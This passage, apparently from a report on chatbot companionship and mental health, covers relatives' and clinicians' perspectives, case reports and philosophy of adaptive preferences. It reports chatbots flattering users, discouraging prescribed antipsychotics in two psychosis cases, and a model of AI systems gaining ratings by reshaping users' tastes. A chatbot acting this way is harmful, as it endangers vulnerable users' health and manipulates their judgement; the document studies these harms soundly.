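Relatives can also see harm where there is none. A daughter who has never read her mother's conversations with a chatbot may assume from news stories that it praises everything her mother says, when in fact it keeps suggesting that she ring her friends from the choir.

Relatives also know less about a person who confides in a chatbot instead of them. If a woman used to call her sister after a bad day and now tells a chatbot instead, her sister hears less about how she is doing. The chatbot may even encourage this. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) lists eight chatbot behaviours with a plausible path to psychological harm, and one of them is a model presenting itself as better than human relationships or as a substitute for them.

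The hurt of being replaced can also affect a relative's judgement. A man who goes by the name Dex told NPR that his marriage ended after his wife said she had begun communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. Other users have told him how important and intimately heard they felt in their conversations, and he has wondered whether he wasn't giving his wife that himself. Someone in that position may pay closer attention than anyone else, but may also find it hard to accept that a chatbot could be doing his partner any good.

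The strain of living with someone can distort a relative's account too. *Comparing self and informant perspectives on neuropsychiatric symptoms in older adults* found that relatives and others who knew memory clinic patients with mild cognitive impairment reported more problems with impulse control than the patients did. Their reports on mood did not differ significantly. The patients may have lacked insight or wanted to make a good impression, but the people around them may also have exaggerated, because irritability and aggression are hard to put up with. A husband who is tired of being ignored at dinner may similarly overstate how much his wife uses her chatbot.

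A relative who dislikes the technology may also get the order of events wrong. The Boston Globe's *She was lonely and depressed. Her ‘beautiful little AI family’ changed everything* (2025) describes Lonnie DiNello, who had been severely depressed for months and credits her AI companions with changing her life. Someone who met her later might assume that the companions had made her lonely. DiNello could be wrong about how much they helped, but a friend who had known her before would know that the depression came first.

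Finally, some relatives want to control the person. A husband might check his wife's phone and decide which friends she may see. Suppose she describes this to a chatbot, which tells her that it isn't normal. She then becomes secretive, spends less time with him and begins to talk about leaving. He could truthfully report that since she started using the chatbot, she had changed, hidden her conversations and withdrawn from her family. On the Human Line form, she would look much like someone in serious trouble. When a marriage is ending or parents are fighting over custody, each side also has something to gain from its own version of events.

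The psychological research should be applied with caution here. Vazire and Mehl's participants chose the friends and relatives who would describe them, and presumably chose people they trusted, whereas relatives who report a harm come forward on their own. They may overlook a problem out of fondness or exaggerate one out of resentment.

### Raising the matter

A relative who is right may still fail to persuade the user. In her essay for the National Humanities Center, Vazire says that small doses of feedback have little effect on how people see themselves. A user who argues with his wife about the chatbot can also resist her view in an unusual way, by asking the chatbot which of them was right.

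Stephan Taylor, a psychiatrist at the University of Michigan who specialises in psychosis, advises relatives to ask questions, listen and avoid judging rather than begin by attacking the belief (Gavin, *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk*). Someone who is developing psychosis may already feel that the world, and their family in particular, is against them, so a confrontation can end the contact that a relative needs to help. Once they are talking, the relative can introduce gentle counterarguments or suggest putting the same question to another chatbot. If someone may harm themselves or others, or is neglecting their basic care, Taylor recommends stronger action, such as calling emergency services or a crisis team.

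Consulting another chatbot, Gemini, helped Allan Brooks give up his belief in a world-changing formula. Taylor says that in some cases of AI-related delusion, asking a second chatbot or spending time away from the first has been enough for the belief to fade. But no trial has compared Taylor's approach with confrontation among chatbot users, and advice designed for early psychosis may be needlessly cautious for a mother who has only stopped going to choir.

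Brooks now helps run the Human Line Project's support group, which has around 200 members. Etienne Brisson founded the project in 2025 after a relative came to believe that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in hospital against his will. Harrison Dupré, in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, describes how the group works. Moderators meet applicants on a video call before admitting them, because people in crisis had joined and posted long, often AI-written defences of their beliefs. New members write an introduction and read other people's. Former users and relatives have separate channels, since many former users want to discuss their beliefs in detail and relatives can find this painful. According to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, the online group is active around the clock, so that members can turn to it at hours when they would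 otherwise open a chatbot.

A stranger's similar story can persuade a user when a relative can't. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, spent months convinced that he and ChatGPT were teaching language models to feel empathy, and his family relationships suffered. He began to doubt it when he saw Brooks on television and realised that ChatGPT had made very similar claims to both of them. James had the same experience when he read about Brooks in a newspaper. A user who learns that the chatbot also told a stranger he was uniquely important has a reason to doubt it, even if he doesn't trust his family's judgment.

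Brisson and Brooks say the method works best when people have already begun to doubt. Brooks gets as many emails from users who insist his discovery was real as from users like Nicholls. He also finds spiritual beliefs harder to shift than scientific ones, which can sometimes be disproved. Nobody has published success rates for the group, and its best-known members are people who recovered. The group can still help relatives even if the user never changes. Marie, whose mother has grown close to a chatbot, told NPR that she no longer has to wonder whether her husband and friends are tired of hearing about it.

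Better evidence comes from addiction, though it is only an analogy. Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT) teaches the families and friends of people who misuse alcohol or drugs and refuse treatment skills such as making sober time more rewarding and choosing a good moment to suggest help. *Community reinforcement and family training and rates of treatment* reviewed 14 studies with 691 participants, mostly wives and parents, and found that the share of people who then entered treatment varied widely. Programmes that gave relatives the most support, with both individual and group sessions, did best. Gambling is probably the closest parallel to a chatbot because it involves no drug, and in all five gambling studies only 12.5% to 23% of the gamblers entered treatment.

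The analogy does not hold when there is no disorder. Success in CRAFT means that the person enters treatment, and the retired teacher may have nothing to treat. Her daughter could still use CRAFT's idea of making the alternative attractive, for example by offering to drive her to the choir. If her mother replies that the choir had bored her for years, the daughter will have learned something she could not have seen from outside.

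## What can clinicians add?

The retired teacher's doctor sees her for a few minutes at a time and knows her far less well than her daughter does. But people tell professionals things they would not tell their children, and a doctor who has treated her for years has notes on how she was sleeping before she started using the chatbot. Psychiatrists also have long experience with patients who are ill but do not believe it.

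### Insight

Psychiatrists once regarded insight as something a patient either had or lacked. *The assessment of insight across cultures* reports that, by that standard, 97% of the patients in one international study of schizophrenia had none. Most psychiatrists now think insight has several parts and varies by degree. In an influential 1990 account, outlined in *Clinical Correlates of Poor Insight in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder*, the psychiatrist Anthony David named three parts: recognising that one has a mental disorder, attributing one's symptoms to it, and accepting the need for treatment.

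A patient can have one part without the others. A man who thinks a website is sending him coded messages may take his tablets because he is exhausted, and still be sure the messages are real. Another may know he has schizophrenia but refuse a drug because of its side effects.

Loss of insight makes people's self-reports unreliable, especially among those who are most ill. Lysaker, Weiden and colleagues (2022), in *Impaired insight in schizophrenia*, analysed data on 1,431 patients in an American drug trial. Clinicians rated how far each patient lacked insight, and patients and clinicians separately rated how severe the illness was.

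| Lack of insight | Patients | Patient's rating of own mental health (1–100) | Severity, by patient | Severity, by clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 309 | 58.5 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Minimal | 258 | 58.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Mild | 387 | 59.1 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Moderate | 339 | 59.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Moderate to severe | 80 | 72.7 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Severe or extreme | 58 | 74.1 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

The patients whom clinicians considered most ill reported the best health, but they made up only about a tenth of the total. The rest broadly agreed with their clinicians about how ill they were, even though many had some loss of insight. So a diagnosis of schizophrenia is not in itself a good reason to disbelieve what someone says about their life, and a milder condition is even less of a reason. The trial may understate the problem, since people who see nothing wrong with themselves seldom volunteer for drug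 trials.

Some of the gap between patient and clinician also comes from how clinicians measure insight. A patient who says she is well when her doctor disagrees tends to score poorly because of the disagreement. Curk, Gurbai and Freyenhagen (2020) object in *Removing Compliance* that most of the main scales give credit for agreeing with the doctor. On the scale used in the drug trial, a patient who denies being ill and refuses medication scores worse than one who denies being ill but takes it, although the second patient understands no more than the first. People can have sensible reasons for refusing treatment, but the clinician decides which reasons count as sensible.

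### A treatment that seemed to fail

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who had become withdrawn and begun to behave oddly. He believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission, and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed daily paliperidone, an antipsychotic.

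After six weeks the patient had improved only a little, which looked like a failure of the drug. His parents said he was becoming more secretive. He had also gone from spending a few hours on gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

A peer support worker on the team won his trust and learned that he was talking to the chatbot for several hours a day. He called it Noah and described it as "the only person that understands me". When he worried about his medication, Noah agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. The drug may have done little because he was not taking enough of it.

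With his and his parents' agreement, the team replaced the daily doses with injections that last about a month, so he no longer had to decide every day whether to take the drug. They asked him about his relationship with Noah and told him they were concerned that Noah's advice had put his health at risk, but they did not argue about whether Noah was right. In four weekly sessions, they explained how chatbots work and why they tend to agree with people. He helped write a safety plan in which he would delete his chat history, switch off the chatbot's memory, use the chatbot only for short supervised tasks, and get his main support from an in-person group for people with social anxiety.

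Over about three months, his delusions became less fixed, he went to more groups and he used the chatbot less. He also began to say that it had misled him about his medication. His shift from endorsing the relationship to regretting part of it is some evidence that his earlier approval depended on his illness or on what Noah had told him.

What made him better is much less clear. The team changed the drug's delivery and his chatbot use at the same time, and his stability closely followed his acceptance of the injections, so regular medication could account for most of the recovery. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that he may also have skipped doses for other reasons, including poor insight, and that nobody has tested long-acting injections for patients whose chatbots discourage treatment. The case is better evidence about how to detect the problem, because the team learned what was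 undermining the treatment only when somebody he trusted talked to him about his evenings.

### A chatbot's verdict on mania

In that case, the account of Noah's advice seems to rest on what the patient said. For *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) read a transcript. Their patient was a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, whose partner and friend brought him to an emergency department in England. About a week earlier, he had taken a large amount of magic mushrooms with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had slept about five hours in six nights and believed his brain had been rewired and perfected.

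He knew he wasn't sleeping but recognised little else as wrong. Doctors prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic, but he declined it, partly because of advice from ChatGPT.

In the transcript, ChatGPT sensibly told him not to leave his job without a plan, to get enough sleep, and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it mostly encouraged him. It told him that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness", offered tips for promoting his revelations, and discouraged the olanzapine. When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, then pointed out that he was "checking in, wanting care". This reassured him that he had insight, when he was in the middle of a manic episode and lacked it.

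Doctors detained him under mental health law, and his care plan barred ChatGPT. He improved over two weeks in hospital. He was mildly manic again when he entered a private clinic. He stopped taking olanzapine there and still recovered. He later called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". He tried the same prompt on a different language model, which suggested he speak to a doctor or another health professional.

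Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The patient had also barely slept and was coping with gambling debts and a parent's death. The transcript does show that ChatGPT contradicted his doctors while he was deciding whether to accept treatment. It doesn't show him asking ChatGPT to be so supportive, though he may have done so in another chat that the doctors never saw.

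### Dependence without psychosis

Most people who defend a chatbot that is harming them are not psychotic. The woman who stays up past 1 a.m. knows she is talking to software and knows she is tired. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, the less obvious harms of chatbots include compulsive use, disrupted sleep, social withdrawal and a narrowing of attention around the chatbot, any of which may also come before a more serious crisis.

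The clinical concept of insight is of limited help in these cases. *The Relation Between Empathy and Insight in Psychiatric Disorders* points out that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, drug problems and behavioural addictions can lack insight too. But the concept assumes the patient has an illness to recognise, and dependence on a chatbot is not an established diagnosis.

Researchers who try to measure dependence on AI disagree about what they are measuring. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* used an eight-item questionnaire about relying on chatbots for information, emotional support and everyday decisions, and treated high scores as reliance rather than addiction. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* adapted tests for internet addiction. A student who consults a chatbot about everything could be rated very reliant in the first study and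 at risk of addiction in the second. Both studies also depend on students' own answers, so they have the same weakness as a company's user survey.

A clinician can contribute knowledge of the same person over time. *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, by the psychiatrist John Torous, describes an invented case that he and his team sent to more than 100 clinicians. A man in treatment for anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder stops going to his weekly support groups. He turns out to be spending several hours each night with a chatbot because it "understands me better than anyone".

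He is in much the same position as the teacher who gave up her choir, except that his therapist already knows he used to find the groups helpful and so does not have to guess whether he had been bored for years. If his anxiety has been getting worse since he left, the therapist's notes may show it even if he has not noticed. But the notes would not show that the chatbot was the cause, because he may have begun to avoid the groups as his anxiety grew and turned to the chatbot afterwards.

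### What to ask

Several groups now advise clinicians to ask routinely about chatbot use. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) recommends asking anyone with new psychosis, mania or a marked change in behaviour, just as clinicians ask about drugs and alcohol. Shaddy Saba of New York University, who co-wrote a *JAMA Psychiatry* paper on the subject, makes the same comparison and favours a nonjudgmental approach, according to InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises*. Shah and Morrin suggest asking which models people use, how often, for what purpose, and with what effect on work and relationships. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas propose a brief check on hours of use, secrecy and reliance on the chatbot for emotional support.

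*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest set of questions. AWARE stands for AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. A clinician might ask what the patient gets from the chatbot that other people don't provide, what it is like to be without it, and whether it has affected decisions about treatment. To detect flattery, it seems especially useful to ask whether the AI has ever responded to the patient's beliefs differently from how other people did.

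Hudon and colleagues present AWARE as a teaching aid. They based it on their reading of the literature, have not validated it, and say that clinicians should not use it for screening or diagnosis. No one appears to have validated any screening tool for harm from chatbots. There is no evidence yet that asking these questions helps patients, but a few questions take little time, and the 19-year-old's case shows what can happen if clinicians ask them late.

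Patients cannot know the answers to some of the questions. In AWARE, the clinician asks how using AI has changed the patient's sleep, work and relationships. To answer, the patient would need to know how she would have slept without it. Participants in the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots could not have made this comparison for their social lives. Hudon and colleagues' example of a good clinical note describes a patient who uses ChatGPT for an hour or two a day, feels understood, copes better with anxiety and sees no ill effects at work or with friends. The same note could describe a patient who was being harmed without noticing.

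A clinician can get around part of this problem by asking a patient about facts rather than causes, such as when she went to bed this week, whom she saw, and when she usually opens the app. She can answer these questions without any theory about the chatbot, and the clinician can ask again in three months and compare. The comparison would show any decline that had been too gradual for her to notice, though it would not prove cause and effect either.

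### What patients leave out

Three in four of the 1,242 American psychologists surveyed in April 2026 said that patients had talked to them about using AI, according to Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026). A psychologist with forty patients would be counted even if only one had mentioned it, so this does not mean that most patients talk about it.

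Surveys suggest that many users keep their chatbot use to themselves. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, of whom 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of these users, 91.7% called the advice at least somewhat helpful, and 63.3% had told nobody that they used a chatbot for it. The survey did not ask whether they had told a doctor. But users were more likely than other young people to have discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months, so some probably had a chance to mention the chatbot and did not.

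A patient may also mention the chatbot but leave out what matters. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist would have learned little from hearing that she used ChatGPT, since most of her conversations were about things like recipes and cover letters. Kahlon and colleagues describe an approach that might bring out more, in which the clinician treats chatbot use as normal, asks about its benefits before its risks, and invites the patient to bring in some conversations. The patient still chooses what to bring, but even a selection lets the clinician read what the chatbot wrote, which relatives rarely see.

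Disapproval could have the opposite effect. In interviews that Kahlon and colleagues review, some people felt rejected when a chatbot's safety measures interrupted them at a low moment, and one began to censor what they typed. Patients may well react the same way to a clinician who looks alarmed.

### Hearing from relatives

Relatives can fill some of the gaps. Shah and Morrin's patient described a spiritual awakening, while his partner described long, emotionally intense conversations that seemed to be reinforcing his beliefs. *Accuracy of self-assessment of real-life functioning in schizophrenia* cites research suggesting that reports from people who know the patient may be the best guide to everyday functioning, but adds that many patients have nobody who can provide one. This may be especially likely for people whose main company is a chatbot.

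Confidentiality mainly limits what clinicians may tell a relative, and it does not usually prevent them from listening to one. The teacher's daughter could write to her mother's doctor about the choir and the evenings with the chatbot. The doctor could ask the mother about both at her next appointment, and share the answers with the daughter only if the mother agreed. The doctor should not promise to keep the letter secret, because the mother may have a right to see her records and could feel betrayed if she found it there. The doctor should also see the patient alone, because a controlling husband could write much the same letter, and his wife could not safely explain it with him in the room.

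### What health records show

Researchers can use health records to look for harm across whole populations of patients. In Denmark, Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings of them. Among more than 10 million notes written between September 2022 and June 2025, they found 181 with these terms, from the records of 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The most common problems were delusions (11 cases), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

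Thirty-eight patients is about one in 1,400, but this is a poor measure of how common harm is, because staff had not systematically asked patients about chatbots. The search could find only what someone had mentioned and staff had written down. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases the tip of the iceberg. He also thinks that such notes have become more common over time partly because staff are more aware of the issue. The researchers stress that the notes do not establish that chatbots caused the problems, and some of the 38 patients might have become just as ill without one.

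*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* covers only patients with psychosis at Vanderbilt University's medical center, from December 2022 to April 2026. The notes of 73 patients mentioned AI in a relevant way. The researchers judged that 28 of them had "AI psychosis", which is a media label rather than a diagnosis. Another 17 had used AI without apparent harm. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes didn't show that they had ever talked to a chatbot. A relative hearing one of these patients talk about AI might easily have blamed a chatbot for the illness.

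The Vanderbilt team sorted cases by the role AI had played, using categories explained in *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026). A chatbot can be a catalyst for new symptoms in a healthy person, an amplifier of existing ones, a co-author of a harmful story, or the object of the delusion. The raters chose amplifier in 64.3% of the "AI psychosis" cases.

In the same group, 60.7% were having their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than among the other patients. People in the early stages of psychosis may be more vulnerable to chatbots, but clinicians may also take a fuller history from new patients and so hear about chatbot use more often. Most of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o, the model behind the sycophantic update of 2025. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4o contributed, because more than half of the study period came after its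 release and more people were using chatbots by then.

Individual cases do not settle whether the chatbot caused the harm. In an earlier case that Augustin and colleagues summarise, a patient's delusions returned when she went back to the chatbot. Their return would be good evidence that the chatbot was the cause if nothing else had changed, but she had also stopped taking antipsychotics.

Both record studies covered people who were already in medical care, and the Vanderbilt study covered only those with psychosis. Someone who has drifted away from their friends and feels fine has no reason to see a psychiatrist. The 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed include people outside medical care, but only when somebody had already blamed a chatbot.

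### Mistaking attachment for illness

Clinicians mostly meet people for whom something has gone wrong, which can make their view of chatbots too negative. In the survey of psychologists, 97% believed that chatbots could reinforce harmful behaviour or dysfunction, but the survey did not estimate how often this happens.

A new diagnosis might make overreaction more likely. *An Echo Chamber of One* warns that people already use "AI psychosis" loosely, even for ordinary heavy use. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, argue that AI psychosis is a familiar illness in a new medium, since people with psychosis have long built radio, television and the internet into their delusions. They accept that a chatbot, unlike a radio, can answer back and agree. If they are right, clinicians can keep looking for the usual signs of psychosis, which do not include an unusual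 relationship with a chatbot.

Suppose a woman calls her chatbot her husband. She knows it is a program, and she sleeps well, does her job and sees her friends. Hudon and colleagues advise clinicians not to assume that a preference for AI is a sign of illness, and nothing else about her suggests that she is ill. But a clinician who has already decided that the relationship is a symptom may take her defence of it as a lack of insight. The clinician would then treat her answer as confirmation of illness whether she agreed or disagreed.

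## When is there good reason to doubt a user who says the relationship is good for them?

If a clinician treats every answer from a woman who calls her chatbot her husband as evidence that the relationship is bad for her, the clinician learns nothing by asking. A fair reason to doubt her must not apply equally to anyone who is happy with their gardening, church or marriage. One possible reason is that the chatbot helped form the tastes by which she now judges it. Philosophers have long argued about when a person's approval of her own life stops being good evidence that it is good for her. They were mostly considering poverty and oppression, so their conclusions only partly apply to chatbots.

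### Sour grapes

In a fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour grapes*, an essay from the early 1980s, to argue against the view that a society does well by people when it gives them what they want. On that view, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, because he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them. Elster called such preferences adaptive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, he thought they form unconsciously, because it is unpleasant to keep wanting something out of reach.

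Some users fit this description. Suppose a man moves to a town where he knows nobody, fails to make friends, starts a relationship with a chatbot and concludes that friends were always more trouble than they were worth. His contentment is poor evidence that he has lost nothing. The retired teacher fits less well, because her choir still meets every week and would have her back. She found something she likes better, which is how people usually drop old hobbies. On Elster's account, her daughter has reason to doubt her only if something prevents her from going to choir, such as eyesight too poor for driving at night. In that case, offering her a lift may make her want to go again.

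Nussbaum (2001), writing about preferences that form over a lifetime, argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that some are a bad basis for policy. Vasanti, an Indian woman she describes, thought her husband's violence was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum proposes a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do, whether or not they choose to. For a chatbot user, this shifts attention from how often she sees her friends to whether she still could. A woman who has let every friendship lapse has lost the ability to see friends, and she may not find out until she needs one. Nussbaum admits that her list goes against what some women want for themselves, and that focusing on ability only partly answers the charge of paternalism.

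Serene Khader drops the claim that adaptive preferences are irrational or unconscious. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that she counts a preference as adaptive if it meets three conditions. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and the person might change it after examining it and experiencing something better. These conditions are strict enough to exclude losing an hour's sleep to a chatbot, though Allan Brooks's 14 hours a day might meet them. The third condition is a prediction, and nobody can confirm it without offering the person the better conditions.

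Khader describes three ways outsiders can misjudge someone's choice. They may assume it reflects her real preference when she is making the best of a bad situation. For example, a carer might talk to a chatbot because she can never leave the house. The reviewer objects that the carer's preferences are then fine and only her options are bad. Outsiders may also treat flourishing as a single quantity and miss a trade-off, such as accepting some loneliness in exchange for a safe place to talk about a violent husband. Finally, they may mistake a different way of living well for deprivation, as a daughter who needs people around her every day could easily do with a mother who does not.

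### Wanting what one wants

Harry Frankfurt considered whether a person wants to have the desires she acts on. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains his best-known examples, all drug addicts. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wishes he did not. A "wanton" addict has the craving but no view about it. A willing addict wants his craving and would do whatever it took to get it back if he began to lose it.

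A user who opens the app each night but wishes she could stop already objects to her own behaviour, so an observer who doubts that the relationship is good for her is agreeing with her. The woman who stays up past 1 a.m. and would not give up the talks is closer to Frankfurt's willing addict, who wants to be addicted. Frankfurt holds that a preference is a person's own if she identifies with it wholeheartedly, and the woman's preference for the talks may well meet that condition.

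Critics think that endorsement is far too weak a test of self-government. If a hypnotist implanted both a craving and wholehearted approval of it, the victim would pass. Further reflection may not help her, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), because whatever distorted her desires may also have distorted her judgement of them. If that judgement needs checking by a further judgement, there is no obvious place to stop. Frankfurt saw part of the difficulty. In a passage quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, he wrote that someone can feel a lack of freedom on realising that the match between his will and his deeper wishes is "only a happy chance". A chatbot cannot hypnotise anyone, but it can affect both a user's desires and her judgement of them. It may be good company in the evenings and also assure her, when she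 wonders about those evenings, that preferring them shows self-knowledge.

John Christman therefore looks at how a desire arose. On his original test, a desire is authentic if the person did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. In his later version, a desire fails the test if she reflects critically on its history and then judges the desire negatively or recoils from it.

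Most people could never run this test properly, because they have no record of, for example, how their parents taught them to like hymns. Chatbot users often have a record in their saved conversations. Suppose the teacher reads back through a year of conversations and finds that whenever she mentioned the choir, the chatbot agreed that it sounded tiring. She might say that it was tiring. But if she felt that the chatbot had talked her out of something she loved, her reaction would be a good reason to doubt her earlier contentment.

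Paul Benson objects that Christman's test fails when the influence is deepest. He describes a successful 18-year-old student who spends a great deal of time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the fashion industry's idea that her worth depends on them. She would probably not have resisted that idea even if she had noticed herself coming to accept it. Brooks, in his second week of believing in his formula, might likewise have reread the whole conversation with pride. Because he could have passed the test that week and failed it a month later, failing it is stronger evidence than passing it.

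Other philosophers are more willing to trust people who endorse a life that outsiders deplore. Marilyn Friedman argues that a woman who stays with an abusive husband can be acting on what she cares about most, if she has reflected and rejected the alternatives, although pressure makes such reflection less reliable. Andrea Westlund requires people to be able to answer to others for their commitments, which a relative can check in conversation. A user who can describe what she has given up and who takes an objection seriously is more credible than one who pastes the objection into the chatbot and reads out the reply.

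### Every preference has a cause

Outside influence alone doesn't discredit a preference. Parents, schools, advertisers and spouses all shape what people want, so if it did, nobody's preferences would count. Unconscious influence doesn't discredit a preference either, because most harmless preferences form without much thought.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, accepts this and says the problem is influence that works only while it stays hidden. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People who hadn't wanted ice cream go out to buy some and suppose that they simply fancy it. If they learned about the advertisements, they would either find another reason to want the ice cream or disown the desire, so the hidden advertisements would no longer fully explain what they wanted. Colburn calls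 this covert influence. The fox is subject to it too, because he could not go on thinking the grapes sour if he knew why he thought so. Someone who knows she can't have one thing and deliberately learns to enjoy another is not under covert influence. Elster called this deliberate change character planning, and both he and Colburn approve of it.

Colburn's account distinguishes between users who might look alike to an observer. A woman who likes her chatbot because it is patient and available at 3 a.m. will still have that reason after somebody points it out. The man who asks about his brother likes his chatbot because he thinks it judges the quarrels fairly, but it would side with almost anyone. His trust depends on not knowing this, so there is good reason to doubt it.

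An obvious test is to tell the user about his mistake. If he then loses interest, his preference rested on the mistake. If he doesn't, the result is unclear, because he may have found better reasons for his preference, or the chatbot may still sway him just as much, as happened with people who read warning labels about sycophancy.

People also have preferences about how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, think any ethics of influence should take these into account. A user might be glad for a chatbot to interest her in astronomy by explaining it well, but object if it did so by praising her every question. They also point out that appeals to what someone would want if she were calm and fully informed rely on standards she may not accept. Some people feel that their truest wishes come out when they are emotional.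 A daughter who claims to know what her mother would want on reflection is therefore also assuming how her mother should reflect.

Uma Narayan would treat any normal adult's choice as autonomous unless the person was seriously impaired, cognitively or emotionally, or had been coerced. Many feminist philosophers find this too generous, since oppression can damage people's choices without impairing or coercing them. Her standard is still a sensible default for judging a stranger's choice. An observer who doubts that a user's choice is autonomous needs to explain what went wrong in that user's case, and it is not enough to say that the chatbot influenced the user.

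### Ten evenings

A numerical example shows why a change of tastes causes such trouble. Suppose a woman has ten free evenings, and she originally values an evening with friends at 5 and an evening with a chatbot at 2. System A reverses those values before the ten evenings begin, and she spends eight evenings with the chatbot and two with friends. System B would have left her tastes alone, and she would have spent three with the chatbot and seven with friends.

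| | Evenings with chatbot / friends | Total by original tastes | Total by altered tastes | What she reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 8 / 2 | 26 | 44 | 44 |
| System B | 3 / 7 | 41 | 29 | 41 |

A company that asks its users to rate their evenings will get 44 for A and 41 for B, and will keep A. But by the tastes the woman started with, A is much worse, scoring 26 to B's 41. Her rating of 44 is sincere, and a better survey would not change it. Economists often infer what is good for people from what they choose, but Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that choices are less reliable evidence when a system helps create the wants it satisfies. Comparing 44 with 41 also assumes that a point is worth the same under both sets of tastes, which nobody could check.

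*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in general. The usual mathematical model of AI training scores outcomes by one fixed rule. In the paper's model, the rule depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. Sometimes no course of action is best under every state of mind the person could reach, so somebody has to choose which state of mind to judge by. In the paper's main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but he would if he became a conspiracy theorist.

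They compare eight ways of choosing and find a flaw in each. The natural one is to score each moment by the person's tastes at that moment, but this gives a system that aims for a high total an incentive to change those tastes early. For example, Bob's first conspiracy theory loses the system 100 points and each later one earns it 100, so converting him raises the total if the system plans for more than two steps.

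The same effect can occur in the woman's case. Suppose system A has not altered her tastes in advance and takes the first two evenings to do so. Its total over ten evenings is then 38, below B's 41. If both patterns continue, the systems tie at 82 after twenty evenings, and A leads from then on. A company that measures satisfaction over several months may therefore reward influence that a short test would have penalised. In other cases, a longer test does expose the damage. Clickbait, for example, attracts clicks at first but eventually loses readers' trust.

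Judging everything by the person's final tastes is worse, because it allows a system to do anything to her as long as she ends up pleased. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human feedback resembles this, since people rate an answer after reading it, and flattering them is one way to get a good rating.

A user's original tastes are not a safe standard either. Charlie, another of their characters, starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, and a therapy chatbot that deferred to his original views would encourage them. Derek, whom they adapt from Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that kept helping him pursue his original ambition would keep him miserable. If the friends in the ten evenings example had been people the woman got drunk with, and the chatbot had helped her stop, the numbers could be the same, but most people would side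 with her altered tastes.

Carroll and colleagues' most cautious standard requires that a system leave the person no worse off than she would be without it, judged by every set of tastes she might come to have. Suppose that without a chatbot the woman would see her friends on seven evenings and spend three alone, and that she values evenings alone at 0 by either set of tastes. Those ten evenings are worth 35 by her original tastes and 14 by her altered ones. System B exceeds both figures, but A falls below 35 by her original tastes. If she would otherwise have seen her friends on nine evenings, the total by her original tastes would be 45, and B would fail too. Having no system always passes, and in several of the paper's examples it is the only option that does. Much good teaching and therapy would probably fail this standard as well.

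The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes the same difficulty with nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. A common defence of nudges is that they make people better off by their own judgment. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) finds this standard clear enough when people know what they want before the nudge, or when the nudge helps them overcome a self-control problem. He finds that the standard gives no single answer when the nudge produces the preferences by which people later judge it, or when they would be content with either outcome.

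*As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) applies this to transformative experiences, which change what people care about as well as what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as an example. Someone facing such a change might be happy with her choice either way. An AI relationship that deepens over a year could be one of these experiences. If so, the woman is right that she is happy with A, but she would also have been happy with B. Paul and Sunstein think that broader measures of welfare might show which life is better, though some of the goods involved may not be comparable.

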